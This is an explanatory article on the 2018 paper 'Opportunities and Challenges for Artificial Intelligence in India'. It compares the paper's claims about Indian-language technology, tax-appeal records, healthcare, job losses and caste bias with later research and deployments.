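# "Opportunities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in India" (Kalyanakrishnan, Panicker, Natarajan and Rao, 2018)

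## What is the paper, and what does it argue?

*Opportunities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in India* (2018) is a seven-page paper by Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan, Rahul Alex Panicker, Sarayu Natarajan and Shreya Rao. They presented it in February 2018 at the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, run jointly by two computing associations, the AAAI and the ACM. They asked how artificial intelligence (AI) could help India's development and what damage it could do along the way. They argued that India should base its plans for AI on Indian conditions and be wary of ideas that had succeeded elsewhere.

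After a short introduction, Kalyanakrishnan, Panicker, Natarajan and Rao discuss three areas where they thought AI could help: Indian languages, old public records and healthcare. They then describe four risks: job losses, caste discrimination, a wider gap between men and women, and neglect of people who are unprofitable to serve. On the final page, they propose steps and safeguards.

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of AI that handles written language, as in translation and web search. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Structured data is information in labelled fields that a program can read directly, such as a table of court cases with a column for the disputed sum. A judgment that mentions the sum in its prose is unstructured. The paper gives sums of money in Indian units. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a lakh crore, the unit for the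 largest sums in the paper, is a trillion. Commas follow the same system, so Rs 4,80,000 means 480,000 rupees.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes castes as ranked social identities that people are born into and marry within. Dalits, the group that suffers most under the system, belong to the social hierarchy but fall outside the caste categories. Because names and addresses often reveal caste, a program can end up sorting people by caste even if it has no field for it.

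### The authors and the AI100 report

Kalyanakrishnan was a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, a leading public engineering university. Panicker was at Embrace Innovations, which makes low-cost warmers for premature babies. Natarajan worked at the King's India Institute, a centre for the study of contemporary India at King's College London. Rao was affiliated with both the law firm Rao Law Chambers and Azim Premji University in Bengaluru. The four do not state who wrote which part, though the longest worked example, on income-tax appeals, seems like a subject a lawyer would choose.

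For Kalyanakrishnan the paper was something of a side interest. In *Intelligent and Learning Agents*, an account of several years' research, Kalyanakrishnan names sequential decision making, learning and exploration as the main topics, and "broader questions on the effects of AI on life and society" as a further interest. *Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan*, a profile in Vidwan, an Indian database of researchers, lists a 2007 paper on robot soccer that Kalyanakrishnan wrote with the American computer scientist Peter Stone. Stone later chaired the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), and Kalyanakrishnan was one of the panel's 17 members.

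AI100 is a Stanford University project that plans to reassess artificial intelligence about every five years for at least a century. Its first report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", came out in September 2016 and covered the next fifteen years in "a typical North American city". AI100's *Overview* describes this focus as a deliberate choice, meant to bring out specific changes in residents' everyday lives. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the project's standing committee and the panel, instead attributed it to a lack of time to consider how much cities and cultures vary around the world. They also agreed with some readers that the panel should have been more diverse in geography and discipline, and they wanted later studies to be more international.

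Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues say they wrote the paper because they found little academic work on what AI would mean for India and nothing of similar scope to their own. They cite the AI100 study, which took a type of city as its setting, as a precedent for focusing on one country. One of them was on the AI100 panel, but the text doesn't support reading the paper as a rebuttal to that study.

The change of setting still altered the contents a good deal. AI100 picked eight domains: transport, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment, home robots and entertainment. Only healthcare is also among the three problems that the India paper works through. The India paper does not mention self-driving vehicles, the AI100 panel's prime example of rapid change. Languages and public records, which take up most of the Indian authors' attention, were not AI100 domains.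 AI100 treated low-resource communities as one domain of eight, whereas the India paper discusses the poor under nearly every heading, as patients without a doctor nearby or as customers whom no company has much reason to serve.

### One country, all the questions

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues call their approach "horizontal". Studies of technology and society, they observe, usually run "vertically": a scholar takes ethics, or law, or employment, or gender, or race, and follows that one topic wherever it leads. They propose to hold the place fixed and look at all of these topics together. (The word "vertical" returns later in the paper with its business meaning, a single economic sector. Healthcare is a vertical in that sense, while languages and public records cut across sectors.)

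The approach lets the authors draw three points from one small example. In October 2017 they used Google Translate to translate two simple English sentences into Hindi and Tamil, and found gender mistakes in the results. In the discussion of languages, they use the mistakes to illustrate a technical shortage, since translation systems need large amounts of text and Indian languages have little of it in digital form. Under the risks, they argue that Google is unlikely to give translation from Tamil to Hindi the same priority as translation from English to Mandarin. In the closing recommendations, they argue for training, because local speakers could correct such errors faster if they had the data and the skills. A paper about only machine translation or only market power would probably not have made all three points.

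The approach also limits the paper's depth. It covers a whole country in seven pages, so most topics get only a paragraph, and it mentions the need for regulation only in its last sentence.

### The case for planning from the bottom up

The authors argue that India needs "to plan 'AI for India' from the bottom up", with attention to its social, political, cultural and economic make-up. They cite a literature on why transplanting ideas from other countries is inefficient and can be dangerous. They acknowledge that India was well behind many other countries in technology, so its engineers and officials would naturally want to import ideas that had worked elsewhere.

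The authors cite only three articles from that literature, on basic research in Japan, whether theories about the life cycle of firms hold across countries, and the design of social media in rural Africa. These articles support the warning by analogy at best, so the argument depends mostly on what the authors say about India itself. They give two rather different kinds of reasons there.

Some of the reasons concern scale. A sixth of humanity lives in India, and the country had a large, young workforce, a fast-growing economy and what the authors call a "vibrant, resilient democracy", so a useful application could reach an enormous number of people. They suggest that AI might streamline the public distribution system, which supplies subsidised food, and they also mention cheaper law enforcement, personalised healthcare and robots on production lines. India's size also magnifies anything that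 goes wrong. These points explain why AI in India deserves attention, but they do little to show that imported AI would fail there. A reader could accept them all and still recommend buying the best foreign system.

The thesis depends more on how India differs from the places where most AI was developed. India has more than 700 languages, and a system trained mainly on Western text will handle most of them badly. It also has caste discrimination, which a check for racial bias would miss. Sambasivan and colleagues later made the argument about bias checks at much greater length. They found that researchers working on algorithmic fairness mostly test for race and gender, rely on American legal concepts, and assume that data describe people accurately, which is often untrue in India. Western fairness methods could therefore give false reassurance there, which would make it risky to transplant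 the safeguards as well as the technology.

Bottom-up planning includes deciding where not to use AI. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues write that AI may be the wrong choice for several of India's problems, and that where it can help, it will often have to withstand cultural forces thousands of years old. They also advise working out how problems depend on one another before trying to solve them. Poor health, for instance, can result from debt or a lack of schooling, which a better diagnostic tool would not fix.

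Near the end of the paper, "bottom-up" takes on another meaning. The authors take up a proposal to complement a "Nehruvian" model, in which knowledge flows from the top down, with a "Gandhian" one, in which it grows from below. (Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, built up science through large state institutions, while Mohandas Gandhi put the village first.) In this spirit, the authors want women, linguistic minorities and rural communities to learn to build and maintain AI systems for their own needs. This is different from planning around Indian conditions, which a ministry in New Delhi could do without handing the work to ordinary Indians.

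Official documents have since used both ideas. In 2018 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, issued its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which refers to adapting the technology to India's "unique needs and opportunities". More recently, according to Indian Masterminds' *India’s AI Strategy Focuses on Inclusion, Jobs, and Open-Source Innovation*, the government's Economic Survey described local innovators, start-ups, municipal bodies and community institutions as shaping an Indian path from the ground up, which is closer to the Gandhian idea. Neither passage is evidence that officials got either idea from this paper.

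### Vempati's wake-up call

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues name Vempati's *India and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) as the earlier work closest in spirit to theirs. Vempati wrote for Indian policymakers in a paper published by Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and called recent advances in AI a "wake-up call". He argued that China was making rapid progress and that India had to treat AI as a critical part of its national security strategy. He also argued that within a few years AI would affect each of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's flagship programmes, including Make in India (manufacturing), Skill India (training) and Digital India (online access and services). Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe their own view as complementary, one that "primarily looks inside India". They do not discuss defence, and they mention China mainly to compare investment in start-ups.

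The two works have more in common than that contrast suggests. Vempati also wrote about jobs, skills and education, recommended AI for detecting tax fraud and preventing leaks in subsidies, and complained that few analyses had looked at India specifically. Vempati's main foreign model, the Chinese search company Baidu, also supports the bottom-up thesis. Baidu had built its speech recognition to understand Mandarin rather than English, and Vempati saw this as a sign that a non-Western country could develop AI on its own terms. Vempati wanted India to copy how Baidu organised and funded research. The product itself had grown out of Chinese conditions, much as Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues wanted Indian products to grow out of Indian ones.

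The two papers differ most on what was holding India back. Vempati thought it was mainly a lack of capacity, with too little domestic cloud computing, too little research funding, and a weak link between laboratories and the market. Vempati proposed a deliberate national policy that drew on examples such as South Korea's $840 million partnership with six corporations. In the later paper, Kalyanakrishnan et al. also call for talent and investment, but they worry more about how the new capacity would be used and who would be left out.

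### What kind of paper it is

The paper makes an argument and illustrates it with examples. The authors ran no experiment apart from the Google Translate test, which they present as a glimpse that "a few minutes on the Internet" can give. They trained no model, interviewed nobody and did not search the literature systematically. Their claims about what is feasible rest on their own judgement. For example, they think an NLP program could learn to extract the disputed amounts from tax judgments, but they did not try to build one. Sambasivan and colleagues, by comparison, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and examined deployments of AI.

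"Opportunities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in India" discusses three problems in some detail rather than surveying the Indian economy. The authors say they prefer this to a long list. The paper names finance, law enforcement, transport, agriculture and environmental conservation among the sectors where AI could be effective. Agriculture gets little more than that and a later mention of crops as one of the subjects on which public data would be useful.

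The risks they discuss are social. They do not consider whether people might lose control of very capable AI systems. The AI100 panel had at least raised that question, though only to dismiss it. The panel called the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "fictional" and saw no superhuman robots on the horizon.

### Two versions, and who has cited them

The paper exists in two versions. The conference website has the submission, from November 2017, and the ACM published the final text in the conference proceedings in December 2018, on pages 164 to 170. The abstract is the same in both, but the published reference list adds NITI Aayog's strategy and works on malnutrition and on corruption in healthcare and education. The strategy did not exist when Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues gave their talk, so they must have kept revising afterwards. The other additions probably support the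 discussion of healthcare, since the submission names corruption among the root causes of poor health without citing a source. The quotations and figures here come from the submission. Its account of government policy dates from late 2017, when India had an AI task force but no national strategy.

By June 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 41 citations of the paper. This modest count is somewhat low because Crossref only includes references that publishers register with it. Some of the citing works use the paper lightly and in varied ways. Sambasivan and colleagues mention it in half a sentence, as work that "outlined opportunities for AI in India", although their subject is much closer to the paper's pages on caste and gender. Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, a call for politically engaged research on search engines, includes it in a list of "anti-casteist"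 computing research. That label is generous, since the paper has only one paragraph on caste discrimination. *The AI Revolution* (2023), a survey of AI in finance, lists it in the bibliography, though the paper names finance as a sector only once.

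## What did the authors think AI could do for India, and has it?

Of the three problems in the paper, language has changed the most since 2017. Indian researchers have built much of the data that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found missing, and the government runs a large translation service that depends on it. The proposals for tax records and healthcare needed people to organise the records and staff the clinics, as well as better software.

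### Hundreds of languages and little data

The authors began from the fact that most digital services worked best in English, which most Indians could not read. They noted that their own paper was inaccessible to 87% of the population. They counted more than 700 languages in India, from six families. Of these languages, at least 20 have more than a million native speakers.

The number of languages in India depends on what counts as a language. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 census identified 1,369 mother tongues and grouped those with more than 10,000 speakers into 121 languages. The Indian constitution recognises 22 "scheduled languages", and most work on Indian language technology has been limited to these.

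Translation systems learn from parallel corpora, which are texts paired with their translations. The authors pointed to a public corpus of 11 European languages with tens of millions of words in each. Researchers working on Indian languages had roughly a hundredth as much.

### The Google Translate test

The authors tested two sentences, "Sita saw her spouse" and "Ram saw his spouse". They translated the Hindi and Tamil results back into English themselves.

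| English sentence | Hindi result, in English | Tamil result, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Sita saw her spouse | Sita saw her husband | Sita saw her wife |
| Ram saw his spouse | Ram saw his husband | Ram saw his wife |

Google Translate rendered "spouse" as "husband" in Hindi and "wife" in Tamil, whether the subject was Sita or Ram. Most Indians know Sita as a woman's name and Ram as a man's, and the English pronouns also showed their gender, but neither clue affected the choice of word. Two of the four translations were therefore right only by chance. The other two were almost certainly wrong, since India has no same-sex marriage. When the authors translated the Tamil sentence about Sita's wife back into English, Google Translate returned "Sita saw his wife", changing the pronoun too.

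One word in two sentences is weak evidence of a translation service's general quality. The test also does not show that a shortage of data caused the mistakes. Gender errors are common in other languages too. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested systems on six languages, including Persian, Indonesian and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender. Google Translate and GPT-4 used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones when the text was about leadership or professional success.

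In *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a problem that more data might not solve. In the natural Hindi for "She completed the project", the verb agrees with the project and the pronoun is the same for both sexes, so a reader can't tell that a woman did the work. The researchers tested five systems on 37,345 examples. In the 15,750 where the English clearly stated a gender, Sarvam's translator preserved it 16% of the time and GPT-4o mini 11%.

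They could raise those figures by favouring translations that kept the gender, adding a word for "man" or "woman" if necessary. In a sample of 150 sentences, two Hindi readers judged that this raised the share that kept the gender from 10% to 81%. Average fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5, and the readers had no clear preference between the old and new translations. Losing a gender is a less serious error than giving Sita a wife. Savi and colleagues included Indian names among their examples but gave no separate score for them, and the models they tested are now old, so we can't tell from their results whether a current system would pass the 2017 test.

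### Pivoting, and why the authors wanted native data

Developers can get round a shortage of data by "pivoting" through a language that has plenty. Suppose a developer wants to translate Tamil into Hindi but has few texts in both. Texts paired with English translations are easier to find for each language, so the developer can translate Tamil into English and then English into Hindi. Mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. Going through English also loses some distinctions, such as whether the subject is a man or a woman, which Hindi verbs often show but English verbs never do.

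Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues accepted that pivoting could help in the short term, but in the long term they saw "no alternative" to systems that collect and deliver data in Indian languages. They gave little technical argument for this, and their reasons seem mostly social. An earlier study had picked languages that were convenient to work on because researchers could find translators on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The authors wanted to start from need instead, and to treat bridging India's linguistic divisions as non-negotiable.

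They also suggested putting more local-language material online first, rather than starting with translation, and then offering search and speech interfaces. Meanwhile, same-language subtitles on videos could help people who read poorly. They thought speech recognition and crowdsourcing could help gather the data, but admitted that speech recognition was itself short of data.

### The data that researchers have collected since

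Much of the collecting has since been done, largely by AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras. *IndicTrans2* (2023) introduced the group's parallel corpus and a translation model for all 22 scheduled languages. *A Review of the Marathi Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that the corpus contains 230 million sentence pairs. The average is more than ten million pairs per language, which is at least as much text as in the European corpus that the authors used for comparison.

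Individual languages differ greatly from the average. Professional translators produced 644,300 of the pairs, between 6,300 and 54,300 per language. For Bodo, Dogri, Santali and Goan Konkani, which had no public parallel corpora before, these translations were almost the only data available.

One version of IndicTrans2 translates directly between any two of the 22 languages, 462 directions in all, so translating Tamil into Hindi no longer requires going through English. The corpus still pairs each Indian language with English, according to *Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation in Low-resource Indic Languages* (2025). Pivoting through English also remains useful for other tasks. In *INDIC QA BENCHMARK*, a test of question answering in 11 Indian languages, translating the material into English and the answer back gave better results than asking a multilingual model directly. This supports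 the authors' view that pivoting has short-term benefits, though these may have lasted longer than they hoped.

Speech data has grown as well. AI4Bharat recorded 23,700 hours in the 22 scheduled languages. Pulikodan and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park and Google DeepMind released 31,255 hours in 105 languages from 158,441 speakers. They showed people pictures and asked them to say whatever came to mind, which let them record people who could not read and languages that have no script. They have transcribed only 2,043 hours, so most of the recordings cannot yet be used to train speech recognition systems in the usual way.

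Mitesh Khapra, a co-founder of AI4Bharat, told the business publication People Matters that fifteen years ago the typical Indian doctoral student in language technology worked on English, and that more now choose Indian languages because the data exist. But Indian languages still make up only about 1% of the text in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, according to *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), although India has 18% of the world's people.

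### Bhashini and the Indian models

The government's language service, Bhashini, offers translation and speech tools to public bodies and developers. AI4Bharat supplies around 80% of its datasets, according to a *TIME* profile of Khapra summarised by DT Next, a Chennai news outlet. According to IANS's *BHASHINI AI can support multilingual access in academic, research settings* (2026), a news agency report based on an official statement, by October 2026 Bhashini handled 36 Indian languages in text and 23 in voice, and its plug-in translated more than 800 government websites. Bhashini had also run its models over 10 billion times. These figures show heavy use but don't measure the quality of the translations. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, told Swissnex, a Swiss science network, that datasets were the most important layer of such a service and that some languages still lacked them.

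Indian developers have also moved from adapting foreign models to building their own. Tamil-LLaMA, for example, was Meta's Llama 2 with 16,000 Tamil word-pieces added and further training. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company whose founders came from AI4Bharat, trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and released them in February 2026. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a much smaller model for which Tamil made up 58% of the training text.

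In November 2026 Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched Chariot-1 with support from the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and standard software splits Indian scripts into far too many, which slows the models down. Chariot's developers noticed that many letters in different Indian scripts correspond to one another, so they mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's and improves performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8% for the same computing power. It is a good example of technology that grew out of Indian conditions, since a developer working on one language at a time would have had little reason to think of it.

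### Do the Indian models work better?

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 languages. It measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The system from Sarvam, an Indian company, did best in 13 languages, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. In Hindi, Sarvam's error rate was 5%, compared with 6% for Gemini and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. No system stayed below 20%, a common threshold for practical use, in every language. Sarvam's error rate in Maithili was almost 25%.

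On text, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, tested models on 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects, translated into 19 Indian languages. Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, beat Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model in every Indian language they tested. In Hindi, Gemma answered 67% correctly, while Sarvam's scores across the nine subjects average about 39%. A second Google model generated the questions and a third graded the answers, which might have favoured Gemma. But Jain and colleagues also scored the English answers by word matching, and Gemma still beat Sarvam.

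*VakyArth* (2026), a test of how well models understand implied meaning, also ranked Gemma first overall, ahead of Sarvam's larger model, even though Gemma had no dedicated training on Indian languages. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), where models had to turn questions into database queries, Sarvam's larger model scored 7.0 percentage points lower in five Indian languages than in English, compared with drops of 6.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 18.6 for an older Gemma. Indian models are harder to compare with each other because Sarvam and BharatGen, another Indian developer, mostly report results on different tests, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found.

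These results support the authors' views on data more than their views on who should build the systems. *VakyArth* found translation weaker in Tamil and Malayalam than in Hindi and Punjabi, and attributed this to their smaller share of training data. But a large foreign developer can also collect Indian data. OpenAI, which says India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, worked with 261 Indian experts to write a test of 2,278 questions on Indian culture (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). Native data probably gives Indian developers a bigger advantage in speech, because the web has so little ready-made speech data for any developer to use.

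### Public records and the tax appeals

The second opportunity lay in records the government already held. The Right to Information Act of 2005 lets people ask public bodies for specific information, though Parliament has since narrowed access to personal information. The authors welcomed the law, but it works one request at a time. They wanted government offices to routinely produce structured data so that anyone could see how well those offices worked.

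They measured data against a five-star scale by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. A court that puts scanned judgments online under an open licence earns one star. It earns two if it puts the details in a spreadsheet, which a program can read, and three if the format also doesn't depend on one company's software. It earns four if it also uses open web standards to give each case an identifier that other people can point to, and five if it also links to other data, such as the record of the same case in a higher court. The authors argued that new systems should aim for five stars, and that AI could help convert the old records that had only one.

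The paper's worked example was income tax. A taxpayer who disputes an assessment goes first to the Commissioner of Income Tax (Appeals), then to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, the High Court and finally the Supreme Court. India's national auditor had published figures showing how many appeals were waiting at each level in March 2015 and how much money was at stake.

| Level | Appeals | Amount in dispute (crore rupees) | Average per case (crore rupees) |
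|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner (Appeals) | 232,000 | 384,000 | 1.6 |
| Tribunal | 37,506 | 145,000 | 3.9 |
| High Court | 34,281 | 37,684 | 1.09 |
| Supreme Court | 5,661 | 4,654 | 0.82 |

The average sum in dispute more than doubles between the commissioner and the tribunal but then falls, though one would expect people to fight longest over the largest sums. The submission says that the average "drops by a third" between the tribunal and the High Court. By its own figures the fall is about 72%, so the authors may have meant that it drops to less than a third. The Supreme Court average is another quarter lower.

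The authors offered two possible explanations. The government might bring most of the appeals above the tribunal and pursue small cases to set a precedent. Or the many cases filed in the previous ten years might still be stuck at the lower levels, distorting the averages there. The second explanation would make sense if newer disputes involve larger sums, but it does not explain why the commissioner's average is so much lower than the tribunal's. A few enormous disputes could also have raised the tribunal's average.

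To choose between explanations, one would need some basic facts that the authors said nobody knew:

- what share of appeals taxpayers and the government each bring at each level
- how often each side wins
- how much money is at stake, on average, in each side's appeals
- how long a case takes from assessment to final resolution

The tribunal and the higher courts kept separate websites with different formats. Indian Kanoon, a free search service, had made the judgments much easier to find, but a researcher still had to read each one to learn the sum in dispute. In one tribunal case, the taxpayer challenged "the addition of Rs. 15,609/- on account of municipal taxes" and another of Rs 4,80,000 for rent. The sum in dispute is 15,609 + 480,000 = 495,609 rupees. To calculate it, a program has to pick out these two figures from all the others in the judgment, read the Indian commas correctly and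 add the amounts. It also has to know that an "addition" here is money that the tax officer added to the taxpayer's income, so the tax at stake is only a fraction of the total.

The authors thought it feasible to train a program for this. Reading documents this way has since become a commercial service. In November 2026, Sarvam released Sarvam Extract, which turns documents into structured information. Other tools make official texts easier to read. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) cites research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed other systems at legal translation. IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026) reports that Bhashini and the national auditor, whose report supplied the tax table, launched software in September 2026 to translate audit reports. The Press Information Bureau reported that the government's AIKosh platform held over 5,500 datasets by December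 2025.

Extraction would answer only some of the authors' questions. A program could read from the judgments who appealed, who won and how much was at stake. To work out how long a dispute lasted, it would have to match the same case across three or four sets of records, which is the kind of link that earns a fifth star. The table also counts pending appeals, which have no judgment to read, so the courts and the tax department would have to publish data on those cases themselves.

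### Healthcare

India had an estimated 15.2 skilled health workers for every 10,000 people, according to a 2013 report the authors cited. The World Health Organization's thresholds for an adequate workforce ranged from 22.8 to 59.4. With a population of about 1.3 billion, India would have needed roughly a million more workers to reach even the lowest threshold. The shortage was worse in the countryside, because few skilled workers were willing to serve away from the cities.

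The authors hoped that AI could help existing staff do more and partly make up for missing laboratories. One of their examples was a software-controlled microscope that detected malaria in the field as accurately as an expert. In another study, researchers used the heart rate and breathing of premature babies in their first few hours to predict which would become seriously ill. The predictions were about as accurate as invasive laboratory tests, which many hospitals cannot afford.

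These examples show what was technically possible, but the authors did not present any of them as a trial in Indian clinics. That is a little awkward because the paper warns against transplanting ideas from elsewhere. At least one citation also looks wrong. The authors say that a 2017 study predicted the recurrence of prostate cancer, but the title in their reference list is about a drug's effects on benign prostate tissue.

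Their Indian example was POSEIDON, a survey that recorded 204,912 patients at clinics in 880 cities and towns on a single day. It showed how visits varied with age, gender and type of illness, and how India differed from Sri Lanka and Singapore. The authors took it as evidence that large-scale data could guide health policy, and suggested that connected medical devices and phone apps could collect such data automatically. POSEIDON makes a good case for collecting data but a weak one for AI, since a preliminary analysis was enough to find these patterns. Its clinics were also in cities and towns, while the shortage of staff was worst in rural areas.

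Some Indian hospitals now use AI for a language problem that the authors discussed. At JIPMER, a large teaching hospital in Puducherry, staff can dictate patients' histories and discharge instructions through Bhashini. At a health summit in November 2026, Bhashini also demonstrated how doctors at AIIMS, India's best-known public medical institute, could talk to patients who speak other languages, according to IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026). Such tools could save doctors time and help patients explain what is wrong. The demonstrations did not measure whether patients received better care, and the shortage of doctors is worst outside teaching hospitals.

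In the speech tests, Bhogale and colleagues also found that even leading systems did very badly with people who had moved to another region. For Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, the state next to Puducherry, the error rate was between 55% and 65%. Migrant workers who share no language with the doctor would benefit most from a translation tool, but it is more likely to get their speech wrong than most people's.

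## Which harms did they fear, and what does the evidence show?

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues covered their four risks in about a page. Most of the evidence they cited was about how Indians already treated one another, because India had few AI systems to study. Researchers have since tested AI models for caste bias many times. There are still more forecasts of AI's effect on jobs than measurements of it.

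### Jobs in call centres and software

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expected AI to put people out of work. They quoted a 2014 McKinsey estimate that 6 to 8 million workers in routine clerical, customer-service and sales jobs "could be affected" by machine learning and by software that handles speech and text. Many of these workers supported relatives, so job losses would hurt their families too. They also wrote that automation was already hurting India's IT industry and that a crisis could come within a few years.

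The word "affected" covers both a clerk who loses her job and one who keeps it but no longer types in invoices. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a paper from IIT Madras, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) try to separate such cases by distinguishing a single task, such as checking a one-time password, from the job that combines it with other tasks. Automating some of a job's tasks eliminates the job only if too little work remains to keep someone employed.

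Basic call-centre support comes close to that point. Password resets, order queries and payment reminders follow a script, and voice software can handle many of them without an expensive model. People still take calls that raise several problems at once or mix languages. Ravindran and colleagues collected industry price guides that list human agents at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and managed voice services at 4 to 9. They conclude that the human costs four to five times as much, but the gap in their figures appears smaller, since the middle of the first range is only about twice the middle of the second.

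They cite Gartner, a research company, which expects AI to resolve 80% of common customer-service problems without human help by 2029. But Gartner also expects each AI resolution to cost more than $3 by 2030, as AI companies stop subsidising their prices. That is more than many offshore agents cost.

Ravindran and colleagues cite an *Economic Times* report that India's top IT firms added only 17 employees, net, in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. They take this as a sign that demand for entry-level staff has fallen sharply. But a net figure doesn't show who joined and who left, or whether AI was the reason. It looks more like a hiring freeze than the mass job losses feared in the 2018 paper, though a freeze is still serious in a country with so many young people looking for work. The figure can't confirm or refute McKinsey's estimate, which counted workers whose jobs might change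 and didn't predict how many would lose them.

Some jobs are also worth losing. Indian society has long forced Dalits to clean sewers. Ravindran and colleagues describe robots that do this work in Chennai, where the former cleaners can retrain as operators.

### The Delhi résumé experiment

The second risk was that AI would learn caste discrimination from the human decisions it copied. Suppose an employer trains a program on old job applications and recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. If the recruiters preferred upper-caste applicants, upper-caste surnames will be more common among those chosen for interviews, and the program can learn to rate applicants with those surnames higher.

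Removing the surnames would only partly help. Besides addresses, Sambasivan and colleagues list language, occupation and spending on beef or pork as clues. They also point out that Indian postcodes reveal less than American ones, because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side.

Current models can infer caste from surnames. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports 93.3% accuracy for people from the Scheduled Castes (the official category for Dalits) in the state of Bihar, where many names include a caste surname such as Paswan. Names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent caste markers, so the risk probably varies by region.

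Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues cited research on wages, employment, imprisonment and bank credit as evidence that decisions in India were biased. They also cited *Labor market discrimination in Delhi*, an experiment by Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues (2009). The researchers sent 3,160 fictitious résumés to 371 advertised software and call-centre jobs in and around Delhi, and assigned the surnames at random so that any difference in callbacks would come from the name.

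For the call-centre jobs, upper-caste applicants received significantly more callbacks than applicants from the Other Backward Classes, an official category for disadvantaged castes that rank above Dalits. The gap between upper castes and Scheduled Castes was smaller. Banerjee and colleagues found no evidence of caste discrimination for the software jobs, or of discrimination against Muslims for either kind of job. They concluded that, overall, caste did not significantly affect callbacks.

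The submission accurately reports the call-centre results but omits the software half of the experiment, which found no evidence of caste bias. The omission matters to its argument because a program trained on the call-centre decisions could have learned a caste bias, while one trained on the software decisions would have had little bias to learn. One plausible reason for the difference is that software recruiters could check technical qualifications, whereas call centres wanted fluent English and a good telephone manner, which are hard to judge from a résumé. Call-centre recruiters may therefore have had more reason to guess from a surname.

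Another experiment would have supported the paper better. According to The India Forum (2026), an online journal, Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent identical applications to more than 500 Indian companies and published the results in 2007. The companies called back applicants with Dalit surnames about two thirds as often as those with upper-caste surnames.

### Do language models discriminate by caste?

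Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose three of 12 applicants for an engineering job. Four applicants had Scheduled Caste surnames, four had Scheduled Tribe surnames and four had others. The researchers matched names to résumés at random and repeated the test 1,000 times. A model that ignored the names would have given Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe applicants about 67% of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 16% and GPT-4 36%.

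The bias shrank a good deal when Zaveri and Shah first showed the models three earlier hires, one from each group. The two groups' share rose to 57% with GPT-3.5 and 63% with GPT-4. When they asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations, the models hardly ever produced Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe surnames, although these groups make up a third of India's workers. Telling the models to include every caste corrected this less well, because the missing surnames then appeared more often in occupations that require little schooling.

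These models are now old, and a newer test got a different result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put Indian names on 210 résumés and had four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) score them out of 100. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between résumés with Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe surnames and the others. They also cite a 2025 study that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

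Individual scores still varied a lot. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues had put Nadar in the disadvantaged group. Another model scored Sneha Yadav, a name from that group, 23 points above Sneha Jha. The researchers picked out these pairs afterwards, so the pairs are better evidence of unstable scoring than of bias against a particular caste. Some of the caste labels are also doubtful. Tamil Nadu counts Nadars among its Backward Classes, not its Scheduled Castes, and errors like this would make a real bias harder to detect.

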